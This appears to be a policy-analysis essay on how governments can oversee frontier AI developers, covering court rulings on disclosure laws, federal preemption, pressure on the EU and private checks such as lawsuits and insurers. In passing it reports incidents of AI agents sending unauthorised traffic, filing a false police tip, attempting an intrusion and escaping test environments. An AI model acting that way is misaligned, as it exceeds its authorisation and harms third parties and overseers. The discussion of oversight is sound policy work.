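Nine days before that hearing, the Ninth Circuit had ruled on California's two climate disclosure laws, and its reasoning may matter more for frontier AI than the training data case. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts that investors can use. But it held that California probably can't make companies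 report their suppliers' and customers' emissions, which they would often have to estimate. It also rejected SB 261's climate risk reports, because these require companies to make predictions about the future and judge how their business should respond.

By this reasoning, a state could defend some AI safety disclosures much more easily than others. A test score or an intrusion by the developer's AI agent is a fact about the developer's operations, like a company's emissions. An assessment of catastrophic risk looks more like a climate risk report, because it predicts something that has never happened and whether the danger is real has become a political question.

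California could argue that a developer describing its product's ability to help make a weapon is not giving a political opinion. It could also argue that SB 53 lets developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards. However, the *X Corp.* court gave little weight to a similar point about AB 587, which required companies to disclose only policies they already had. SB 53 requires more, since a large developer without a safety framework has to write one covering ten matters that the state chose.

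Other Ninth Circuit decisions have blocked some disclosure duties and upheld others. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe one that blocked a duty to report the risks that online services pose to children, partly because the duty made businesses give opinions about harmful content. The court has also struck down cancer warnings about chemicals whose danger scientists dispute, but upheld a city's warning about radiation from mobile phones. A duty to report how a model performed on a named test would avoid most of these difficulties, unlike a duty to say how dangerous the model is.

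A disclosure rule is also easier to defend in court if someone can use the information in a transaction. Buyers can use a report published with a new model, but a summary of internal use concerns a model that nobody can buy yet. California might have to argue that the summary matters to investors, or that confidential reports to a regulator deserve more lenient treatment than public statements. Sending a report to an official isn't enough by itself, since the *X Corp.* reports went to the Attorney General.

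In the climate ruling, one reason the court gave for rejecting SB 261 was that California could cut emissions by regulating them directly. A state might similarly find it easier to defend a rule requiring developers to isolate their test environments than one requiring them to publish their views on the risk. That would be awkward for people who favour transparency as a gentle first step. Developers could still challenge some safety rules as limits on speech, especially rules about what a model may say.

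Legislators can limit the damage from a bad ruling by putting duties to disclose facts and duties to disclose predictions in separate sections. The Ninth Circuit has asked a lower court whether the duty to report suppliers' and customers' emissions can be separated from the rest of California's emissions disclosure law. If it can't, the law firm Morrison Foerster thinks California will probably lose the whole law, including the part the judges accepted.

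No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 on these grounds, and the rulings on AB 587, AB 2013 and the climate laws are all preliminary. The climate decision was also divided, with Judge Bennett favoring blocking the emissions reports entirely, reasoning that information doesn't become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* suggests that this disagreement could lead the full court or the Supreme Court to review the case.

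### Can Washington override the states?

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. A federal law can set a *floor*, a minimum that states may exceed, or a *ceiling*, a limit that they may not exceed. If Congress required developers to publish a safety framework but did not require an audit of it, Illinois could keep its annual audit requirement if the federal law were a floor, but not if it were a ceiling.

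Congress has so far refused to limit state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. President Trump then tried to restrain the states without legislation. In Executive Order 14365, signed on 11 December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI rules in court. The order also withholds part of a federal broadband grant from any state whose AI rules are "onerous".

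An executive order can't cancel a state law. Alan Butler, who leads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this objection within days, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) covers his campaign against later federal moves. The federal government can still sue a state, withhold money or lobby its legislators, which can work even if no court rules the state law invalid.

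#### Utah and Colorado

Utah's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Doug Fiefia, a Republican, wrote the bill, and it cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate.

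The timing suggests that the letter mattered, but many bills fail without one. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew the bill and plans to reintroduce it. He may find more support next time. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so opposing the White House on this issue didn't keep him from winning.

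Colorado retreated from a law it had already passed. Its 2024 AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending, not with frontier risks. xAI and the Justice Department challenged the act in court. On 27 April 2026 a magistrate judge barred Colorado from enforcing the act until the court ruled on xAI's request to suspend it, and on 14 May the governor signed a much narrower replacement.

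The new law requires businesses to tell people when software will help decide something important about them, to explain bad outcomes, and to allow appeals. EPIC says the law drops many safety and testing requirements. No court decided whether the original act was valid.

The lawsuits probably made a retreat more attractive, but they can't fully explain it. A state working group had proposed the new wording in March, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026), and Colorado had postponed the original act in 2025, before the executive order.

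The FTC has taken a different approach. On 1 July it voted to seek comments on a proposed policy statement that would treat a law like Colorado's original act as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Implied preemption applies if a company can't obey both the federal and the state law, or if the state law obstructs what Congress intended. But a policy statement only sets out how an agency reads the law, and a court would still have to agree. EPIC argues that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws at all.

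#### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could settle the matter with a statute. The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as the state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The California, New York and Illinois laws deal mostly with these subjects. States could still enforce their general laws, protect children and decide which AI systems to buy.

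On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would turn this ceiling on state laws into a floor, leaving stricter laws in place and overriding weaker ones. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

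Even a federal floor could lead to lawsuits, because it isn't always obvious which of two laws is stricter. A federal law might give developers 72 hours to report but cover every intrusion into someone else's computers, while a state law gives them 24 hours but covers only physical injuries. Congress would need to specify who compares the laws, and whether to compare them as a whole or duty by duty.

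The bill's prospects are also uncertain. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January, short of the 290 and 67 votes needed to override a presidential veto if every member voted. None of the three speakers at a December panel that Keith covered expected a comprehensive federal law soon.

#### One national standard or many

At that panel, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued for a single standard. States may define the same product differently or impose duties that conflict. Some states already require websites to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do it. Large companies can pay lawyers to work out how to comply, but a small one may stop serving customers in that state.

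Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the association's chief economist estimates preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About 94% of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. The figure rests on the association's own assumptions. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law.

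These arguments are stronger for AI laws in general than for frontier laws. The main frontier duties fall only on large developers, which California, New York and Illinois define almost identically. A developer can meet all three reporting deadlines by following the shortest one. The burden would be more serious if twenty states required different audits, but that hasn't happened.

State legislators reply that they act because Congress hasn't, and that their experiments show Congress what works. In June, 203 legislators from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws proposed in another House draft. Fiefia told the panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". But he would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Butler wants Congress to adopt the strongest protections any state has written.

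Catastrophic risks are a natural subject for federal law, since a cyberattack or an epidemic won't stop at a state border. But a federal ceiling, which would bar states from setting stricter rules, would make every resident depend on one federal enforcer whose leaders the president can replace. It would also stop states from correcting a bad definition while Congress was slow to amend it. A federal floor would avoid both problems by giving developers a common minimum that states could exceed, though it would lead to some duplicated work.

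### American pressure on Europe

The EU faces pressure from the United States over its digital rules. In February 2025 Trump told his officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or regulations burden American companies. In November his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, linked lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium to changes in the EU's rules. After the European Commission fined X in December, the US trade representative threatened to retaliate against European service companies. The State Department then barred five Europeans from visiting the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the EU's digital rules.

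The EU has since postponed part of its AI Act. The amending law, the digital omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many duties for "high-risk" systems would have started. According to the National Law Review's report on the omnibus, the duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and policing will now start on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Those for systems built into products such as medical devices will start on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The omnibus also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material.

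Critics blame the delay at least partly on Washington. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that the Commission was preparing to weaken the act under pressure from technology companies and the US government. But the delay also had European causes. The technical standards companies were supposed to follow weren't ready, many member states had not appointed their authorities, and more than 40 European business leaders had asked for a two-year pause. The Commission published its proposal five days before Lutnick's offer on steel, so the offer can't have caused it, but earlier American threats might have contributed.

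The omnibus also didn't postpone the duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on American companies. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models on 2 August 2026, as planned. If Washington's wishes had been the main reason for the delay, these duties would probably have been the first to be postponed.

Pressure could still affect how the Commission uses its powers, and this would be harder to see, because a fine that officials decided not to propose would leave no public trace. The Commission delayed its competition fine on Google for only a few days, and it opened an investigation of Grok about a month after the American visa bans. These cases suggest that threats can slow European enforcement, but they don't show that threats have stopped it.

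The effect of American pressure is much clearer in Canada, though the dispute there was about a tax rather than safety. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's tax on large digital companies. Two days later Canada announced that it would drop the tax to restart the talks. Canada sends most of its exports to the United States, so it had more to lose than the EU. A government in that position may find it hard to enforce an AI law against an American developer, even if no court or legislature objects.

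### When can a government bind a foreign developer?

A legislature can write a law that covers companies anywhere in the world, but enforcing it against a company based elsewhere is harder. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, and requires a foreign provider to appoint a representative in the EU. AB 2013 applies to any system "publicly available to Californians".

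Fines may not change the conduct of a company based abroad. Data protection authorities in France, Italy and Greece fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, for collecting photographs of people in their countries, and in 2024 the Dutch authority fined it another €30.5 million. Clearview had no office in the EU and said that European law didn't apply to it. The Dutch authority noted that earlier fines had not changed Clearview's conduct, and considered holding the company's directors personally liable.

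A company has more to lose in a country where it has customers, staff or money. If it refuses to pay a fine, a court may be able to seize its assets or an authority can keep its product off the market. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek told Italy's data protection authority in January 2025 that it didn't operate in the country, the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The DeepSeek app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still download the company's open-weight models.

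American states can also set conditions for selling to their residents. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although farmers raise nearly all of those pigs in other states. That reasoning applies less well to a model that a developer uses only internally, because the developer isn't selling it in California. SB 53's rules on internal use are easiest to enforce against companies whose offices and engineers are in the state, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

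The government where a developer is based has by far the most power over it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the US government ordered the company to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Faegre Drinker reports that Anthropic disputed the reasons but disabled both models for every customer because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. A foreign authority could have blocked the models for people in its own country, but it would have needed Anthropic's consent or US help to inspect them at the company's offices or stop their use everywhere else.

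## Which conditions are necessary, and can one make up for another?

No government has every condition that would help an oversight body. The US government could make Anthropic withdraw two models, but it had no published standard for such decisions. The United Kingdom has expert testers without legal powers. California has a disclosure law and a prosecutor willing to sue, but the agency that receives its incident reports can't inspect anyone. Governments therefore need to know which missing conditions they can do without and which they can make up for in other ways.

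### What different writers require

Two of the main reports on California's approach, one by Bommasani and colleagues and the other by Singer and colleagues, share several authors and the motto "trust but verify". Bailey also starts from disclosure. Anderljung and Korinek (2024) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* for a federal regulator with much stronger powers. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) ask in *Who Can Say No?* who can actually stop a developer.

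| Work | Condition | Necessary or desirable? | Argued or assumed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bommasani and colleagues | Publication, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection, incident reports | Desirable, as parts of a package | Argued from past regulation, including consumer products and energy |
| Bommasani and colleagues | New legal powers for AI | Not always necessary, because existing powers may be enough | Mostly assumed |
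| Singer and colleagues | Better independent testing and fuller incident reports | Necessary as AI advances | Argued from the pace of AI |
| Singer and colleagues | Companies able to design their own safeguards | The approach depends on it | Mostly assumed |
| Bailey | Mandatory transparency | Desirable, as a starting point | Argued from the pace of AI |
| Anderljung and Korinek | Safety standards, official access to information, power to enforce | Necessary | Argued from three features of frontier models |
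| Anderljung and Korinek | Expert officials | Necessary | Mostly assumed |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | Authority, information, independence, accountability and time | Necessary | Argued from theory and older institutions; partly true by definition |

These writers disagree partly because they want different results. Singer and colleagues mainly want evidence for later policy, and a publication duty can supply some of that without a strong regulator. Anderljung and Korinek want officials to be able to keep a dangerous model off the market. They argue that frontier models develop abilities nobody predicted, that safeguards against misuse often fail, and that abilities spread quickly after release. If they are right, officials have to act before release, and a publication duty alone doesn't give them the power to do that.

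In January 2024, Anderljung and Korinek doubted that the Commerce Department could stop a dangerous release even if it knew about one. In June 2026, the department stopped access to Anthropic's newest models by using export controls, which were written for other purposes. This supports Bommasani and colleagues' view that existing powers may sometimes be enough.

The same episode tests two other conditions, expertise and clear rules. Dean Ball, a former White House official who now works at OpenAI, complained in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that even the administration didn't know what a company had to do to get permission, so officials would refuse every request. Most of the staff at CAISI, the federal testing centre, were reportedly under a stop-work order at the time. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that the shutdown lasted 19 days. Officials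 could therefore change a developer's conduct without expertise or published standards, but they couldn't show that they had stopped the right model or tell its developer how to fix it.

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene in time, with someone answerable for failing to do so. Their five conditions follow largely from that definition. They also collected 50 older mechanisms, from football referees to bank supervisors, and found that almost all began as a single rule. But a list of famous mechanisms leaves out the single rules that never developed further, so it can't show how often a single rule grows into something larger. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend.

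The most useful condition that Rosenbacke and colleagues add is time. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July. They had better access than any regulator and plenty of expertise, but neither made up for the late check. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each developer to publish how long it took to build a model and how long an independent team took to complete a predefined review. A widening gap between the two would be a warning, though the length of a review doesn't determine its quality.

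The collapse of Credit Suisse in 2023 is a clear example of why legal power is not sufficient. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over the bank and used many of them, but it never used the strongest.

### When can one check replace another?

Two checks can replace each other if they do the same job. Suppose that inspectors find 40% of false reports and employees independently expose 30%. Together they expose

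1 − (0.6 × 0.7) = 58%.

But information from employees can't make up for a missing penalty. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer caught filing a false report faces serious consequences only one time in five. Adding information from employees then raises the chance that a false report leads to serious consequences from 8% to about 12%. Even perfect detection would raise it only to 20%. A second source of information therefore does little if the authority rarely acts on what it learns.

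| Possible substitute | What it can supply | Main weakness | What it needs from courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private lawsuits | Internal documents, compensation, orders to change conduct | Slow, and someone must have a loss to sue over | Everything |
| Insurers | Higher premiums, safeguards as a condition of cover | The largest losses may be uninsurable | Judgments that make developers pay for harm |
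| Employees | Early warnings from inside | They can't order a stop | Protection from retaliation |
| Investors | Votes, and the threat to withhold money | They often profit from speed | Penalties for misleading them |
| The press | Publicity | It depends on someone revealing the facts | Protection from censorship and abusive lawsuits |

All five rely on courts, so none can make up for a government that ignores its courts. The Chinese pollution experiment showed that publicity can work without independent courts, but in that case the central government wanted the plants to comply.

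### The suit against five developers

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance by developing models they can't control, and that California's Unfair Competition Law allows a challenge to this as an unlawful business practice. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

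As private parties, the plaintiffs must first show that they lost money or property. They say the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so the argument could succeed.

They also need evidence. The complaint from Platkin LLP quotes company leaders on the danger and cites press reports of incidents, including a false tip that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police and an attempt to break into the University of New Mexico's digital library. Much of this material is public only because companies or victims revealed it. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs can ask the judge to order the release of internal documents, but nobody can sue over an incident that is unknown outside the company.

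The remedy, a general halt, is also blunt, whereas a regulator could hold back one model until its developer fixed a particular fault. A judge who found a general halt too drastic could order something narrower, but would then face the same technical questions as in California's own suit against OpenAI.

The case has barely begun. The day after the filing, Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* noted that nothing had changed for people who use these models. Even a preliminary answer can take a long time. Florida had asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

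Private lawsuits can also discourage companies from slowing AI development. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google after the companies' leaders publicly supported a slowdown, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to develop AI more slowly, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Their lawyer says that private agreements shouldn't control AI safety, which is a reasonable concern. But a regulator can weigh a slower product against a safer one, while an antitrust court mainly considers whether the agreement harmed competition.

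Litigation may be too slow for a technology that changes this quickly. The FTC brought a monopoly case against Meta in 2020 and lost in November 2025, partly because the market had changed in the meantime. *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (Batt and Dinçer, 2025) reports that many observers saw a mismatch between the pace of antitrust cases and the pace of technology. Litigation can still be very expensive for companies in the end. Meta recently agreed to a $17 billion settlement, though with state attorneys general rather than private plaintiffs. A speaker quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming ‘Tokenocracy’ Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* said that lawsuits were necessary because the United States had gone three decades without a framework for social media.

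### Insurers, employees and investors

Insurers could act before anyone is hurt, but they care only about losses they would have to pay. Suppose a $10 million safeguard cuts the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one in a thousand. The safeguard is worth $100 million to the public but only $1 million to an insurer whose policy pays at most $1 billion, so the insurer has no reason to insist on it.

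The problem may be worse, because insurers may not offer cover at all. According to the nonprofits' complaint, Anthropic told prospective shareholders in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. American reactor owners faced a similar limit in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only about $60 million per plant. Congress added a government guarantee in 1957, and federal officials kept licensing reactors.

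Insurers are more promising for smaller and more frequent harms, such as an agent damaging a customer's files. The threat of a lawsuit can also make voluntary checks more attractive. Under one of California's new laws, an audit can help a company reduce its legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. This incentive is weak if the company is unlikely to lose in court.

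Employees have influence over developers because they are hard to replace, but they don't always use it for safety. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. Many of the staff stood to gain from a planned share sale. Altman was back within days. The board had the legal power to overrule the company's leader, but opposition from the staff made that power ineffective.

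Rosenbacke and colleagues put more hope in pension funds and other very large investors, which own shares in nearly every big company, including the banks and hospitals that use AI. They can't escape a widespread failure by choosing different shares, so they have a reason to ask developers who has the power to stop a dangerous model. But a fund that pressed a developer to slow down would bear the whole cost, while all the others shared the benefit. Investors have also committed enormous sums to rapid growth. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite an estimate that Anthropic signed computing deals worth up to $517 billion in 11 months.

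Securities law helps investors learn about the risks. Anthropic's warning about insurance appeared in a filing it had to make before selling shares to the public, but the warning didn't oblige Anthropic to do anything about the danger.

Groups that want more private oversight often accept these limits. Fathom's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* argues that private firms are essential for their technical knowledge, but only a government can legitimately decide which risks the public should bear. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation would let accredited private verifiers help with examinations but leave every binding consequence to the government.

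### Do weak duties lead to better law or delay it?

A disclosure duty that sets no safety standard and lets nobody inspect is weak, but supporters see it as a way to learn. Singer and colleagues hope it will produce evidence, and *Radical Optionality* expects reporting rules to also help governments build expertise in securely collecting, analysing and sharing information about frontier systems. Officials are unlikely to develop these skills without reports.

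Critics worry that a weak duty takes the place of a better one. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, compare quick legislative fixes to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make every later change harder. They mainly criticize using old laws for new technology, and they support transparency rules. But they want an expert agency to enforce those rules, along with rules on safety testing, competition and data.

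Publication can also give false reassurance. Rosenbacke and colleagues recommend it as a first step, but they expect much of what is published to be "fluent, plausible and impossible to check", and they think markets will take it as a sign that someone is handling the problem. They would accept a developer's answer only if it names a responsible person, a date, a number that others can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested. A developer could admit that it has never stopped anything and still pass.

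The supporters' case would be stronger if officials changed a rule because of something a developer had to report, or if there were evidence that the office receiving the reports was becoming more expert. The critics' case would be stronger if legislators cited a weak duty as a reason to reject a stronger one, or if public demand for safety rules fell after the weak duty passed. A stronger law wouldn't settle the matter by itself, since a scandal could have led to it without any reports.

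SB 53's first year gives critics little support in California. On 18 November 2026 the state published recommendations for much stronger rules, summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026):

- baseline safety standards that the state sets, instead of each company
- mandatory independent testing during training, development and deployment
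- wider incident reporting
- power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required audits and the ability to shut a model down. Two years later, after signing the weaker law, he is asking for similar powers. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of Californians in a spring 2026 Carnegie survey said the government should require testing of advanced models. Without a comparable survey from before the law, it is unclear whether support rose or fell.

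There is also little sign that SB 53's reports caused the change. The governor's announcement cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped their test environments, and the lack of federal action. The best-known incident, the Hugging Face attack, fell outside the law's reporting rule. Confidential filings may still have contributed, because the Office of Emergency Services advised on the recommendations. The office's first public summary of the filings isn't due until 2027.

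There is even less evidence on expertise. Michael Chen, who wrote the Carnegie report with 12 others, now works at the Office of Emergency Services, so the office has recruited at least one person who knows the law well. But another co-author has joined Anthropic, and Ball, who advised the group, has joined OpenAI.

Critics have a better case against the federal FRONTIER Act. As introduced, it would have prevented states from adding to its transparency and reporting duties, so a modest federal law could have blocked stronger state ones. Congress hasn't passed it, and California's recommendations aren't law either. Newsom leaves office in January 2027.

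### What has to come first?

Some conditions have to exist when a duty begins because their absence does damage that nobody can repair later. Reports need a secure filing system from the start, since an office can't take back a leaked description of a weakness. Developers also need to be required to keep records from the start, because even a better-funded inspector can't later examine logs that a developer has deleted. Limits on how officials may use a report also need to come early, because one act of retaliation could make every developer more guarded.

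Definitions also need to come early. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for making testing, whistleblower protection and liability all depend on "severe risk" without defining the term. The framework leaves CAISI to develop the missing test methods later, together with the companies it would assess. Test methods can reasonably improve over time, but a developer can't comply with a reporting duty, and an employee can't know whether the law protects a warning, until someone has defined what the duty and the protection cover.

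Under a reporting duty, an office can build expertise over time. From the first day it needs at least one person who can recognise an emergency, but it can hire others as it learns what developers send. A duty to get approval before release requires enough testing capacity from the start. If a testing centre can examine six models a year and developers submit 20, it must either delay 14 or approve them without examining them properly. This problem arises in *Check Before Launch*, where the think tank Third Way calls for mandatory vetting of frontier models but considers CAISI's budget too small to assess them systematically.

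Public criteria should also be in place before officials get the power to stop releases. De Mooy asks for published thresholds, fixed time limits, understandable outcomes and someone accountable for the decision. She notes that export controls have long used published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while the government has kept its own assessment methods secret. Officials could likewise announce which abilities will trigger a review without revealing the test questions. They can have an emergency power to halt an attack in progress before all this is in place, provided that the power expires quickly.

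It is harder to say whether audit standards or audit duties should come first. California will require AI auditors to register from 2029, though Newsom has moved some deadlines forward by about a year. Its rules will bar auditors from checking their own earlier work, or from using anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the client within the past 12 months. Illinois's audit duty starts in 2028, so developers there may have to hire auditors before the profession has settled standards. Delaying the duty might not help, because few people will train to do audits that no one is required to buy. Illinois could instead start on time and have officials repeat part of the first audits.

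Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a longer sequence for establishing the power to stop a developer. The developer first publishes who holds that power, then signs a contract giving an outsider a share of it, and later a statute makes the arrangement compulsory. American banking followed a similar path. Before the United States had a central bank, New York's banks let their own clearing house examine them and expel those that failed. A contract can take effect without a legislature, but it binds only the companies that sign it, and a company may withdraw if a stop would be very costly. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore say a contract can't replace a statute.

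Congress should preempt state laws only once federal oversight is working. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could displace state laws quickly, while a federal system would take years to build. During those years, developers might have no working oversight. Congress could avoid this gap by keeping each state duty in force until the federal agency is receiving and checking the reports that will replace it.
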